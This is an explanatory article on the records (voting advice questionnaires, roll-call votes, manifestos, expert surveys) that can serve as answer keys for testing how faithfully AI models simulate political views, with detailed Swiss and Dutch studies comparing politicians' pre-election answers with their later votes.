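# Stated positions, votes and other references for testing how faithfully AI models represent political views

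## What a simulated viewpoint is and what it can be checked against

People often ask language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about someone else's political views. For example, they ask where a party stands on rent control, how a senator would vote on a bill, or what young farmers think of a trade deal. A simulated viewpoint is the answer a model gives when asked to speak as a named person, party or group, or to report their position. Its fidelity is how closely it matches the real views of that person, party or group.

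A voter may ask a model to report a party's position ("Does this party want a higher minimum wage?"). A researcher may instead tell the model to answer as a particular person. Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, gave models a politician's name, age, country and party, told them to adopt that identity, and asked them to vote for a proposal, vote against it or abstain. To simulate a group of voters, a researcher repeats this with many profiles and counts the answers.

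To represent a group faithfully, a model must reproduce its minority views as well as its majority view. Suppose that 60 of 100 young farmers favour the trade deal and 40 oppose it. A model that answers "favour" for all 100 profiles gets the majority right but all 40 opponents wrong. *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026) also distinguishes recognisable political patterns from fidelity to a population, which includes the diversity of its opinions.

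### The model's own leaning

Asking a model for its own view on the minimum wage is different from asking it to simulate a politician's. Kreutner and his co-authors asked models to vote both with a politician's identity and with no instruction except that they were helpful assistants. Much of the research on political bias in AI concerns the leaning that models show by default, without an assigned identity. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), for example, compares the positions of six models with those of eight Swedish parties on 97 propositions, and cautions that a model's positions can be numerically close to a party's without the model endorsing that party. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares models' choices in Swiss referendums with the parties' voting recommendations.

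A model's report of a party's position can be false in a way that the model's own leaning cannot. If the model reports that a particular party opposes a fuel tax, anyone can look up the party's position and may find the report false. If the model opposes the tax when asked for its own opinion, a critic may dislike the answer or wish that the developer had kept the model neutral, but no fact about the world makes it incorrect. The leaning might still distort the report, for example by pulling every party a little towards the model's default. That would be an error in the simulated viewpoint, and a tester would again need a record of what the party holds to find it.

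Developers' efforts at neutrality don't answer this second kind of question. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) notes that chatbots are built to avoid political opinions of their own. Voters still use them to research the candidates.

### Who relies on these answers

One such voter is Adam Johnson of Morgantown, West Virginia, who spent hours one September evening going over the 2026 midterm ballot with ChatGPT. MPR News' *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reproduces part of the exchange. On immigration, the chatbot listed Senator Shelley Moore Capito's support for stronger border enforcement, funding for the immigration agencies, the Laken Riley Act and the Trump administration's border policies. It gave far less about another candidate, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and wrote that little detailed material on her immigration views was public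 and that it had avoided assigning her generic Democratic positions without evidence. A fair check on the two answers would have to draw on different kinds of evidence, because Capito has a record of decisions in the Senate, while Fetty Anderson, who has never sat there, has only what she has said and done elsewhere.

Voting advice applications, which predate chatbots, are websites that ask users about a list of policy questions and compare their answers with those of parties or candidates. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) report in *Polistemics* that Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and the Dutch StemWijzer each reach large audiences before national elections, and that newer tools such as wahl.chat replace the fixed questionnaire with generated explanations of party programmes. An ordinary chatbot can imitate this service. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave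 Google's Gemini the policy preferences of 6,022 German voters and had it recommend a party to each, a task that depends on knowing where the parties stand.

Campaigns want simulated voters, and Republican strategists in the United States use AI to estimate quickly how voters feel about events such as the Iran war, as Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports. Social scientists use "silicon samples", in which a model receives the characteristics of real survey respondents and answers on their behalf. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) builds "lawmaker agents" that rate texts as members of the Swiss parliament might.

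### The records a tester can use

To score any of these answers, a tester needs a reference, which is a record of real positions to compare them with. Researchers also call it the answer key or the ground truth. Most records that could serve as a reference capture either a stated position, which is what a person, party or group says it supports, or an enacted position, which is what it does when a decision is made, especially how it votes.

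Questionnaire answers are the most convenient statements to use because they already have the form of a test. Each item in the Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer data consists of a party, a policy statement, a label (agree, neutral or disagree) and a short rationale. The parties supply their positions shortly before an election, knowing that voters will read them and that the website will use them to match people to parties, so they have a strong incentive to give the answers their target voters would like to see.

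Academic surveys of sitting politicians remove some of that pressure. *How and why party position estimates from manifestos, expert, and party elite surveys diverge* (Ecker, Jenny and colleagues, 2021) argues that members of parliament should be less strategic when they answer anonymously and no election is near. *Recovering a Basic Space from Elite Surveys* (Saiegh, 2009) adds that party discipline and vote trading distort votes but not survey replies. An anonymous reply can help place a politician's party, but it cannot be used to check a model that simulates her, because nobody can trace the reply to her.

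A party publishes its manifesto before an election to set out what it would do in office. Ecker and colleagues describe the manifesto as the most strategic of the records they compare, because a party writes it to project the image it thinks will win votes. The party can't present itself however it likes, though, because it has a past record, activists who would object to a sudden change of position, and credibility to lose. Manifestos range from pamphlets to very long documents. Where a party issued none, researchers have substituted a general programme, a leader's speech or an estimate interpolated from other years.

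Individual politicians give speeches throughout the term, but how well those speeches reveal their personal opinions depends on who controls speaking time. In *The Politics of Parliamentary Debate*, Proksch and Slapin argue that parties that gain votes by appearing united monitor what their members say in debate, while parties whose members must win votes under their own names give them more freedom. A 2015 Cambridge University Press blog post about their work, also titled *The Politics of Parliamentary Debate*, recounts a German case from 2011. The President of the Bundestag gave speaking time to two members of the governing parties who rejected their own government's euro policy. Party leaders unanimously criticised the decision, and even those who agreed with the two members expressed concern. Where leaders control speaking time this tightly, the debates don't record the views of dissenters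 who stay silent.

Speeches can also serve as either the model's input or the reference it is tested against. The Swiss lawmaker agents are compared with ratings drawn from the same lawmakers' speeches. Kreutner and colleagues instead put speeches into the prompt to tell the model what a proposal was about, and used recorded votes as the reference.

A roll-call vote is a parliamentary vote that records each member's choice by name. Some scholars regard roll calls as the gold standard for estimating politicians' positions, and Saiegh explains why others do not. Members may vote strategically, and party leaders press them to conform. Much of the bargaining happens before a proposal reaches the floor, and the proposals that get there may be an unrepresentative selection. Many parliaments rarely publish individual votes. Absences are even harder to interpret than votes, since the member may have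 been ill or may have preferred not to be counted.

In an expert survey, political scientists who study a country place its parties on policy scales. In spring 2003, the Chapel Hill survey, a long-running European series, asked its experts to rate the position each party's leadership had taken on European integration during 2002, from 1 (strongly opposed) to 7 (strongly in favour). The experts are not seeking votes themselves, but they have to base their judgements on evidence, and *Reliability and validity of the 2002 and 2006 Chapel Hill expert surveys* (Hooghe, Bakker and colleagues, 2010) lists speeches, manifestos, roll calls and news reports among their sources. An expert placement may therefore blend what a party says with what it does, and it usually describes a party rather than an individual legislator.

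For groups of voters, the only references are survey replies and election results. *How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025) treats a poll as a kind of conversation, in which respondents use their answers to act on the world as well as to describe it. Someone might choose "strongly disapprove" mainly to send the government a message. Election results don't have that problem, but they come only as totals because the ballot is secret. A researcher who wants to know how a particular person voted has to ask, and the answer is again a stated position.

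### One politician, two answer keys

Ines Vogt is an invented candidate for an invented parliament. In March a voting advice application asks her whether the country should introduce a tax on petrol and diesel, and she ticks "agree". She wins her seat. In November parliament votes on a bill to introduce the tax, and she joins her party in voting against it.

Suppose someone asks a model whether Ines Vogt supports a fuel tax, and the model answers "supports". A tester who uses the March questionnaire marks the answer right, but one who uses the November roll call marks it wrong because she voted against the tax. The other records might not settle the question. Her party's manifesto may never mention fuel, she may not have spoken in the debate, and an expert who puts her party at 4 out of 10 on environmental policy has not given a yes or a no on this tax.

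A careful chatbot could reply that Vogt backed the tax in a questionnaire in March and voted against it in November. That reply is true whether the answer key is based on the questionnaire or the vote, and it is more useful to a voter than one word. But it cannot be marked correct on a test that accepts only "agree", "neutral" or "disagree".

How much this matters depends on how many politicians, like Vogt, vote differently from how they answered a questionnaire. Researchers have measured this by comparing Swiss candidates' questionnaire answers with their later votes. The rarer the mismatches, the less a model's score can change when a tester switches between questionnaire answers and votes as the answer key.

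### What "her view" can mean

The two testers disagree because "Vogt's view" can mean three things. The first is her sincere preference, the policy she would choose if she had nothing to gain or lose by it. The second is her public commitment, recorded in the questionnaire, which is what she has told voters and what they can hold her to. The third is her conduct in office, which the roll call records.

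Nothing records the preference. Political scientists who estimate positions from votes or texts accept this. *Computational Measurement of Political Positions* (Parschan and Jakob, 2025) quotes Michael Laver's description of such positions as "unobservable constructs buried deep in the brain". Vogt's case shows why it is hard to infer a preference from the records. She may have believed in the tax all along and given way to her party. She may never have believed in it, and ticked "agree" because her district is full of cyclists. She may have changed her mind over the summer, when fuel prices jumped. Or she may still want a fuel tax but have disliked this bill, which spent the revenue on motorways. All four explanations fit the same two entries, an "agree" in March and a "no" in November.

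It is unclear whose preferences count as a party's. The Chapel Hill survey covers the leadership's position, while Ecker and colleagues average the positions that a party's members of parliament report for themselves. For a divided party, these methods could give different positions even if both were applied correctly.

### Reliability, validity and baselines

A measure is reliable if it has little random error, so that repeating it gives nearly the same result. It is valid if it captures what the researcher means to measure. The roll call on the fuel tax is about as reliable as a record can be, since anyone who looks up Vogt's vote will find the same "no". It is also a valid measure of her conduct, but it may badly misrepresent her sincere preference, and looking it up again will not correct that. A reference is therefore valid or invalid for a particular claim, and a tester who calls a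 key "valid" has to name that claim.

Reliability is fairly easy to check. When eight experts place the same party, the closer their scores are to each other, the more reliable the average is. Models can be checked in a similar way. They can give different answers to the same question, so Kreutner and colleagues put every question to each simulated politician three times.

Validity is harder to check because there is no true value to compare with. The usual method is to compare independent measures. If manifestos, experts and politicians' own replies all put a party in the same place, and there is little reason to think they share a bias, each lends the others some support. Hooghe and colleagues concede that this check would miss a bias common to all the measures, though they think such a bias is implausible in their data. When the measures disagree, as they do over Vogt, the comparison does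 not show which one is closer to what she believes.

Finally, a model's score means little without a baseline, which is the score of a simple rule that the model must beat to show any knowledge. Suppose Vogt cast 100 recorded votes in her first year and voted in favour 80 times. A program that always prints "for" scores 80 per cent without using any information about her, so a score of 82 per cent is very little evidence of knowledge. A rule that copies the majority of her party is harder to beat. It gets her November vote right but may get her March answer wrong, so a tester who changes the answer key must also recalculate the baseline.

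## Swiss candidates' questionnaire answers and their later votes

In Switzerland, researchers can compare individual politicians' answers with their votes. The main Swiss voting advice application, smartvote, sends its questions to every candidate and publishes each reply under the candidate's name, whereas the German and Dutch applications send theirs to parties. Politools, a non-profit association, has run smartvote since 2003. According to the site's *Frequently asked questions*, about 85 per cent of candidates had a smartvote profile for the 2023 national elections, and around one voter in five used the site. Candidates who leave any question blank don't appear in its recommendations.

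Candidates who win seats in the National Council, the 200-member lower house, have every vote they cast recorded electronically. They are also freer than most members of parliament (MPs) to vote against their party. The Swiss government doesn't fall when it loses a vote, so the governing parties need less discipline, and majorities change from bill to bill. Party leaders have few formal sanctions. Voters can add candidates from other parties to a party's list or give a candidate two votes, which rewards candidates who have a profile of their own. Swiss MPs who vote against their questionnaire answers can therefore seldom say that party leaders forced them to.

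### Turning answers and votes into matches

Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner (2009), in *The Strength of Promissory Representation*, searched the National Council's debates from 2003 to 2009 and found 34 votes on the same question as a smartvote item, or nearly the same. The subjects include membership of the European Union, adoption by same-sex couples, a minimum wage, a ban on building minarets and fixed retail prices for books. Most of the votes took place within four years after the election for which the candidates had filled in the questionnaire. Five took place shortly before election day, so close to when the MPs answered the questionnaire that they can't show whether an MP still held a position after the campaign.

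The two records use different scales. On smartvote a candidate could fully agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or fully disagree, with no neutral option. An MP can vote yes, vote no, abstain or stay away. Schwarz and his co-authors reduced each pair to 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch:

| Questionnaire answer | Votes yes | Votes no | Abstains | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully or weakly agree | 1 | 0 | 0 | no score |
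| Fully or weakly disagree | 0 | 1 | 0 | no score |

If Ines Vogt, the invented candidate, had ticked only "weakly agree" before voting against the fuel tax, her vote would still score 0, the same as if she had fully agreed. An abstention would also score 0, whatever her answer had been. If she had missed the vote because she had flu, the item would be left out of her average. It would also be left out if she had left the chamber to avoid breaking her word in public, so abstaining can lower an MP's average but walking out can't.

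*Keeping Promises*, a 2014 chapter by Fivaz, Louwerse and Schwarz, reanalyses the same 34 items and adds a study of Dutch parties. It treats abstentions as missing too, and the number of matched pairs falls from 4,944 to 4,800.

### How often the answer and the vote agree

Schwarz and colleagues put overall congruence at about 85 per cent, and Fivaz and colleagues at 86.3 per cent. A tester who used the questionnaire as the answer key would therefore expect the opposite of the recorded vote on roughly one matched item in seven. Abstentions explain much of the small difference between the two figures. If all 144 missing pairs were abstentions, counting them as mismatches would lower the later figure to just under 84 per cent. The party averages from 2009 also imply a figure nearer 84 than 85.

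Those averages vary a good deal. In this table the second and third columns come from the 2009 paper and the last from the 2014 chapter:

| Party | Average match per MP (abstention = mismatch) | Lowest MP | Share of all votes that match (abstentions dropped) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats (SP), left | 0.91 | 0.71 | 93.4% |
| Greens, left | 0.89 | 0.75 | 93.7% |
| Swiss People's Party (SVP), right | 0.84 | 0.68 | 86.6% |
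| Free Democrats (FDP), centre | 0.77 | 0.50 | 80.3% |
| Christian Democrats (CVP), centre | 0.73 | 0.50 | 75.8% |

The two centre parties usually decide which side wins, joining the left on one bill and the right on the next. This requires MPs who are willing to compromise, and Schwarz and colleagues suggest that compromising partly means departing from what they told voters. In each centre party, at least one MP's votes matched their questionnaire answers on only half of the items, so the answers predicted that MP's votes no better than chance.

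How firmly a candidate answered matters even more than these party differences suggest. In Fivaz and colleagues' counts for the four answer options, 92 per cent of the 3,635 "fully" answers matched the later vote, compared with only 66 per cent of the 1,103 "weakly" answers. The weak answers made up less than a quarter of the total but produced 57 per cent of the mismatches. If a tester records "weakly agree" as a plain "yes", the answer key fairly represents what the candidate told voters but predicts her vote poorly, and is wrong about one time in three. Keeping the four options separate would at least show which entries are less reliable predictors.

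### The pull of the party line

The best predictor of a mismatch between an MP's answer and vote is whether the answer contradicts the party line, meaning the position most of the party's MPs took in the vote. MPs almost always voted as they had answered when their answer matched the party line, but Schwarz and colleagues found that they voted with their party about two-thirds of the time when the two conflicted.

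They estimated the size of this effect with logistic regression, which works with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so an event with a probability of two-thirds has odds of 2. The regression gives disagreement with the party a coefficient of −3.69 for the odds of a match. The coefficient is a natural logarithm, so disagreement divides those odds by e^3.69, or about 40. The odds that an MP will vote against her own answer are therefore about 40 times as high when that answer contradicts the party line.

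The 2009 paper describes this as a 40 times higher probability, which is a mistake. Dissenting MPs abandoned their answers about two-thirds of the time, so their odds of doing so were about 2. Dividing by 40 gives odds of 0.05 for MPs who agreed with their party, and a probability of 0.05 / 1.05, or a little under 5 per cent. The probability of a mismatch thus rises from about 5 per cent to about 67 per cent, which makes it roughly 14 times as high. It could not be 40 times as high, because 40 times 5 per cent is 200 per cent. (The 5 per cent is approximate, since the coefficient also allows for the other factors in the model.)

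The 2014 chapter has a different error: its text gives an odds ratio of about 500, but its coefficient of −3.98 implies a ratio of about 54. The text probably should have said 50. With that correction, the two analyses agree closely.

The rates of 5 and 67 per cent average out at about 15 per cent only if roughly one answer in six contradicted the party line. Those answers would account for nearly three-quarters of all the mismatches. A rule that ignored the questionnaire and copied each party's majority would have predicted about nine votes in ten, slightly more than the MPs' own answers did, although nobody can apply that rule until the party's position is known.

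A model that knows only an MP's party will answer correctly wherever she agrees with her party, so only the items on which she dissents can show whether a model knows anything more about her. On those items, her questionnaire answer and her roll-call vote are opposite about two times in three, which makes it hard to test a model that speaks for a named MP.

### Why dissenters fall into line

Schwarz and colleagues offer three explanations and don't claim to know which is right. Party colleagues may persuade or press a dissenting MP to vote with them. She may never have cared much about the issue, which they think is more likely in the centre parties, where MPs have traditionally had more freedom. Or she may have answered the questionnaire strategically. Fivaz and colleagues later found that whether an answer was weak or firm still made a large difference after they allowed for disagreement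 with the party, which supports the second explanation.

An MP might also change her mind in response to later events. If that were the main cause, mismatches should become more common as the time between the questionnaire and the vote grows. Fivaz and colleagues tested for this and found an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

Both analyses may also overstate the effect of pressure from colleagues, because they take the party line from the roll call and not from what the party's other candidates answered. If everyone in Vogt's party ticked "agree" to a fuel tax, and all of them then voted against a bill that spent the revenue on motorways, nobody would have dissented or given in to pressure, but the data would show the whole party as dissenters who had fallen into line. Any loose fit between a question and a bill can produce cases like this, and each one inflates the odds ratio. The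 researchers limited the problem by choosing close matches, but a bill nearly always contains more than a one-sentence question does.

According to the Swiss research magazine Horizons, a study of 866 MPs in Switzerland and three other countries found that conscientious MPs who are in regular contact with their voters tend to vote against their party more often.

### Smaller effects

The remaining effects are modest, and some did not hold up in the reanalysis. In the 2009 paper, an incumbent's odds of voting as she had answered were about a third higher than a newcomer's. The odds were about 30 per cent higher on a party's core issues than on other issues, and about a third lower for MPs of centre parties than for other MPs. Schwarz and colleagues had no direct measure of what each party cared about, so they took as its core issues the three policy areas, out of eight, on which its candidates'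 answers were most alike. Fivaz and colleagues instead used experts' ratings of each issue's importance to the party, and the core-issue effect became too small to distinguish from zero. The incumbency effect also became too small to distinguish from zero, but the centre-party effect held up.

The odds that an MP's vote matched their questionnaire answer were nearly 60 per cent higher when the vote was published. In those years the council published individual votes for only about a third of its roll calls, and MPs knew beforehand which ones. This difference doesn't prove that politicians keep their word because voters are watching, since 30 MPs could demand publication and may have done so on votes where they already meant to keep their promises.

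The journal version of the paper, *Pre-Election Positions and Voting Behaviour in Parliament* (Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner, 2010), adds that MPs from small electoral districts were less likely to change position. In the 2009 analysis, an MP's age, sex and language made no measurable difference.

### Questions that never came to a vote

Schwarz and colleagues could match 15 of the 70 questions in the 2003 questionnaire and 19 of the 73 in the 2007 one to votes in parliament, about a quarter of the total. Parliament had not voted on anything close enough to the rest by the time the study ended, sometimes because the political agenda had moved on and sometimes because the question was too broad for any single bill to settle.

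Fivaz and colleagues acknowledge that their figure may not hold for questions outside this group, and it is hard to guess whether it would be higher or lower for them. Parties have often worked out a firm position on a question that reaches parliament, which would raise congruence, but they have also had to bargain over it, which would lower congruence. A tester who uses an entire smartvote questionnaire as the answer key relies mostly on answers that these studies never compared with a vote.

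The 34 votes are also a tiny part of what the National Council decides. *Mining Democracy* (Etter, Herzen and colleagues, 2014) counted 2,494 votes in the two years from December 2011 alone. Etter and colleagues compared overall patterns in answers and votes, so they didn't need to match individual questions to votes. They used principal component analysis to find the few dimensions along which people differ most. Three dimensions captured 58 per cent of the variation in candidates' answers to the 2011 questionnaire and 66 per cent of the variation in the elected members' votes. Politicians formed tighter clusters in parliament than during the campaign, which Etter and colleagues attribute mainly to coalitions.

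That is what one would expect if dissenters tend to end up following their party, and it comes from a later parliament and a separate research group. But it is weaker evidence than a matched comparison, because it compares all the candidates with only those who won seats and can't show whether any particular MP kept a particular answer.

More recently, smartvote itself compared candidates' answers with parliamentary votes for 2019 to 2023. On its home page, it summarises the result as "(mostly) a match" and reports that the link between promises and behaviour is much stronger than people often assume, though with some deviations. The summary gives no percentage, so readers can't tell from it whether the figure of about 85 per cent has changed since 2009.

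Daniel Schwarz and Jan Fivaz, who worked on these comparisons, also have a stake in the result. smartvote's *Project & Team* page lists them as founding members, and the site is more useful to voters when candidates keep their promises. Their figures rest on recorded votes and follow a simple published rule, so this is no reason to dismiss them, but an outside replication would be welcome. Researchers at the University of Zurich are developing a computer-assisted method for measuring whether Swiss MPs keep their campaign promises.

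### Answers written for an audience

Some Swiss parties give their candidates guidelines for filling in the questionnaire. Fivaz and colleagues cite a survey in which 10 per cent of candidates had followed such guidelines to a considerable extent and another 45 per cent had followed them on a few specific questions. Dutch parties, which answer their questionnaires as organisations, have admitted to answering strategically.

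Party guidelines on how to answer the questionnaire can raise congruence as easily as lower it. A candidate who copies her party's recommended answer and later votes the party line scores a perfect match, whatever she thinks of the policy. Etter and colleagues noticed that left-wing candidates gave unusually similar answers, and suggest that guidelines may be part of the reason. The left-wing parties also have the highest congruence, at over 93 per cent, which may partly reflect coordinated answers as well as kept promises.

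Fivaz and colleagues argue that a strategic answer is a problem for representation only if the politician later votes differently. That is reasonable for a voter who wants to know what a candidate will do in office. But the vote can be strategic too, so a match between the answer and the vote is not evidence that the politician sincerely holds the position.

In *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025) used smartvote data from the 2019 and 2023 elections to calculate how much a candidate could gain by changing her answers. They measured visibility, which is how often a candidate appears among a voter's top recommendations, counting as many places as the canton has seats. They then searched by computer for the answers that would make an invented candidate most visible. In almost every canton, this candidate reached the top places in more than half of the recommendations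 and was more visible than every real candidate. In Zurich, only 2 of the invented candidate's 75 answers were at the extreme ends of the scale.

A party could exploit this without a computer by having all its candidates soften each "yes" to "rather yes" and each "no" to "rather no", which could raise its visibility by as much as 248 per cent.

The advantage came from the formula that smartvote then used, which squared the distance between a voter's answer and a candidate's. "No" counted as 0, "rather no" as 25, "rather yes" as 75 and "yes" as 100. If a candidate moves from "yes" to "rather yes", her squared distance from a voter who answered "yes" grows from 0 to 625, but her squared distance from a voter who answered "no" shrinks by 4,375, from 10,000 to 5,625.

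According to smartvote's *Voting recommendation* page, the site now uses a "city block" model, which adds up plain distances. The same move now puts the candidate 25 points further from the first voter and 25 points closer to the second, so the earlier imbalance is gone.

Berdoz and his co-authors measured an incentive but did not show that candidates acted on it. Even if many did, congruence would stay the same, because "yes" and "rather yes" both count as agreement. But if firm supporters of a policy ticked "rather yes" to score better under the formula, testers could no longer treat a weak answer as a sign that the vote may go the other way.

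Politicians' answers can be inaccurate even in academic surveys, where voters are not the audience. *Self-Selection and Misreporting in Legislative Surveys* (Bundi, Varone and colleagues, 2016) compared Swiss federal MPs' answers to a 2014 survey with parliamentary records. The survey asked whether they had formally requested an evaluation of a public policy in the previous four years. The researchers then searched the 9,203 questions, motions and other interventions submitted to parliament in that period. Of the 97 MPs who gave a definite answer, 45.4 per cent reported their activity correctly, 41.3 per cent claimed more requests than the search found, and 13.4 per cent claimed fewer. The search found no requests by 17 of the 32 MPs who said they had made several.

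MPs who thought well of evaluations were more likely to overclaim, which suggests that some gave the answer that fitted their idea of a good parliamentarian. Others may have forgotten or had a broader idea of what counts as an evaluation. The survey asked about past activity, so it doesn't show that MPs misstate their policy positions. But the overclaiming is a good reason to consult the roll call, where one exists, before asking MPs how they voted.

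## Dutch parties' election positions before and after joining a government

No Dutch party has won a majority of seats since proportional representation was introduced in 1917, so parties that want to govern have to negotiate a joint programme with rivals. Each gives up some of what it told voters. Switzerland has no such binding agreement, and its MPs vote in line with their pre-election answers about 86 per cent of the time. In the Dutch half of their 2014 chapter, Fivaz and colleagues measured how far parties in a coalition depart from their answers.

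The study starts from the 2006 election, after which the Christian Democrats (CDA) stayed in government with two new partners, the Labour Party (PvdA) and the ChristenUnie, a smaller Christian party. It also covers seven opposition parties.

Members of the Dutch lower house usually vote by a show of hands, and the record lists parties instead of individuals. Members of a party nearly always vote together. Fivaz and his co-authors therefore compared each party's votes with its answers to two voting advice applications, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. The applications determine a party's position differently, as Garzia and Marschall (2012) explain in *Voting Advice Applications under review*. StemWijzer invites party representatives to workshops where they help draft the statements. Kieskompas asks parties to place themselves, but its experts may correct the answers.

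Parliament later voted on 49 of the statements, or on something close to them. Where it had voted several times on the same statement, the researchers took the party's most frequent vote. They dropped neutral answers, which left 433 pairs, each made up of one party's answer and its vote:

| Parties | Pairs | Votes that match the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Government (CDA, PvdA, ChristenUnie) | 134 | 51.0% |
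| Opposition (seven parties) | 299 | 81.6% |
| All | 433 | 72.2% |

(The counts in the chapter's appendix give a slightly higher overall figure, 73.2 per cent.)

The government parties' answers predicted their votes about as well as tossing a coin. In a regression that allowed for party size, ideology and several other factors, being in government cut the odds that a party's vote matched its answer to about a seventh. A party's size and its distance from the political centre made no measurable difference once the regression took government membership into account. The government figures come from three parties in a single coalition, so the answers of parties in another coalition might predict their votes noticeably better or worse.

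### The CDA's votes on nuclear power

Before the election, the CDA said it favoured more nuclear energy. It then voted against motions from right-wing opposition parties asking for more nuclear power, and against motions from left-wing opposition parties demanding a moratorium on new nuclear plants.

A tester who built an answer key from the first set of motions would record that the CDA opposes nuclear energy, but one who used the moratorium motions would record that the party supports it. Fivaz and colleagues conclude that the CDA seemed to prefer leaving the matter to the government. They think the government parties scored low mostly because such parties reject the opposition's proposals even when they agree with the general message.

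A coalition party has good reason to do this. If the CDA helped the opposition pass a motion that its partners disliked, the partners could do the same on another issue, and the agreement that kept all three in office would start to break down. A vote cast for this reason reflects what the party has agreed to do with its partners, so it is poor evidence of what the party thinks about nuclear power.

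The counts in the appendix fit this explanation. A party that voted against every motion would contradict its "agree" answers and match its "disagree" answers, at least where the motion asked for what the statement described. Across all ten parties, 66 per cent of the "agree" answers matched the later vote, compared with 80 per cent of the "disagree" answers. Just under half of all the answers were "disagree", so a party that voted against everything would have matched nearly half of its answers by accident, which is close to the government parties' 51 per cent. But the appendix doesn't separate government from opposition parties, so these counts can't confirm the explanation.

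Opposition parties can stick to their stated positions more easily than governing parties can. Many of the Dutch parliament's votes are on opposition motions, most of which fail. An opposition party can propose a motion taken straight from its programme, vote for it, lose, and tell its supporters that it kept its word. Its votes therefore follow its stated positions closely, but it hasn't yet had to compromise on them. The liberal VVD went from government to opposition after the 2006 election, and its votes in government might have looked quite different. The study can't show whether they did, because it compares different parties during one term and doesn't follow the same party in and out of office.

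A model that represents the CDA needs different information depending on which of the two answer keys is used. Predicting the party's vote on a nuclear motion requires information about who proposed the motion and who is in government. Those facts are more likely to mislead the model when someone asks whether the CDA favours nuclear energy.

### Issues that matter to the party

Parties kept to their answers more often on issues with high salience, meaning those they give a lot of attention. As in the Swiss analysis, Fivaz and colleagues measured salience by experts' ratings, which came from the 2010 Chapel Hill survey and ran from 0 to 10. Each extra point multiplied the odds of a match by about 1.27. (The chapter's text gives 1.32, but its coefficient of 0.24 gives e^0.24, or 1.27.) Three extra points would roughly double the odds, raising a 50 per cent chance of a match to 67 per cent.

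The experts gave these ratings in 2010, when they could have seen how the parties had behaved since the election. An expert who had watched a party fight for an issue in parliament might have rated the issue as important for that reason, which would exaggerate the effect. An earlier study by the political scientist Robert Thomson measured salience from manifestos and found that it made no difference to whether Dutch governments carried out their parties' promises.

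Firm answers looked more dependable than weak ones, as they did in Switzerland. On Kieskompas, which allowed both, 87 per cent of the "fully" answers matched the vote, compared with 69 per cent of the others. But the regression tested this on only 196 pairs, and the effect of firmness was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

### When the motion and the statement differ

The researchers graded how closely the motion in each Dutch pair matched its statement, from 0 to 100, and kept the pairs that scored at least 50. A grade of 50 meant an adequate match on a somewhat different issue, 80 a good match with stronger or weaker wording, and 100 a near-perfect match.

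Parties voted as they had answered more often when the match was graded higher. Fivaz and colleagues describe the effect as small. The coefficient of 0.03 is small for a single point, but the grades in use span 50 points. Moving from a grade of 60 to 90 multiplies the odds by e^0.9, or about 2.5, which would raise a 60 per cent chance that a party voted as it had answered to 79 per cent.

Loose matching lowers the score because an answer to one question says little about a vote on another. Suppose a party votes as it answered on 85 per cent of questions, but a careless researcher pairs 20 of its 100 answers with motions about something else. Those 20 pairs will match about half the time, by chance. The researcher will count 68 matches among the 80 sound pairs and 10 among the rest, and report congruence of 78 per cent. More generally, if *c* is the party's true congruence and *u* is the share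 of unrelated pairs, then

measured congruence = (1 − *u*) × *c* + *u* × 0.5

Such errors pull every party's score towards 50 per cent. They can't explain why government parties scored so much lower than opposition parties, since both voted on the same motions. If anything, they made the difference look smaller than it was.

A motion that goes further than the statement can distort the comparison more than an unrelated motion. A party that wants one new nuclear plant can truthfully tick "agree" to more nuclear energy and then reject a motion for five. That pair will always count as a broken position, and moderate parties will produce more such pairs than extreme ones.

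Matching may also account for part of the difference between the two countries (72 versus 86 per cent), because the Swiss half of the chapter used only good or very good matches, while the Dutch pairs were looser.

### Research on kept promises

A larger body of research examines whether governments carry out their parties' manifesto pledges. In the main comparative study, *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017) followed more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries. They included only pledges specific enough for a researcher to establish later whether the party had kept them, which excluded statements such as "We support fair treatment for all". Specialists on each country then used laws, ministerial decrees, budgets and statistics to judge whether each pledge was fully, partly or not fulfilled.

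Researchers agreed more often on whether a pledge had been kept than on what counted as a pledge. In a test on part of a Canadian manifesto, pairs of researchers agreed on an average of about 74 per cent of the statements that at least one researcher had counted as pledges. When seven researchers judged whether governments had kept 40 pledges, pairs of them agreed 93 per cent of the time.

The most detailed results are in a manuscript of the same study, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2016), which covers 54 campaigns. Parties that entered government kept 59 per cent of their pledges at least partly. British parties, which governed alone with a majority, kept 86 per cent. Sharing power can make a difference within one country. In Sweden, the Social Democrats kept 87 per cent when they governed alone without a majority, while the four-party coalition that followed them kept 68 per cent.

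Lacking a majority did little to reduce a party's odds of keeping its pledges if it governed alone. For a party in a majority coalition, the odds were about 66 per cent lower than for a party governing alone with a majority. (The manuscript gives 76 per cent, but its odds ratio of 0.34 means a reduction of 66 per cent.) Within coalitions, the prime minister's party was more likely to keep its pledges than its partners were, and a pledge had nearly twice the odds of fulfilment if another coalition party had made a similar one. Controlling the relevant ministry made no clear difference, which suggests that coalition partners bargain over policy together rather than leaving each minister to decide alone.

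Coalition partners can't all keep their promises when those promises conflict. Before the Dutch coalition of 1994 formed, Labour had promised to raise welfare payments in line with private-sector wages, and the VVD had promised to freeze them. The government partly kept Labour's promise, so the VVD's went unfulfilled. Thomson and colleagues add that a party may have good reason to make promises it doubts it can keep, since they give it something to concede in negotiations and show its core supporters where its loyalties lie. Some positions in an answer key built from manifestos or questionnaires may therefore be starting points for negotiation.

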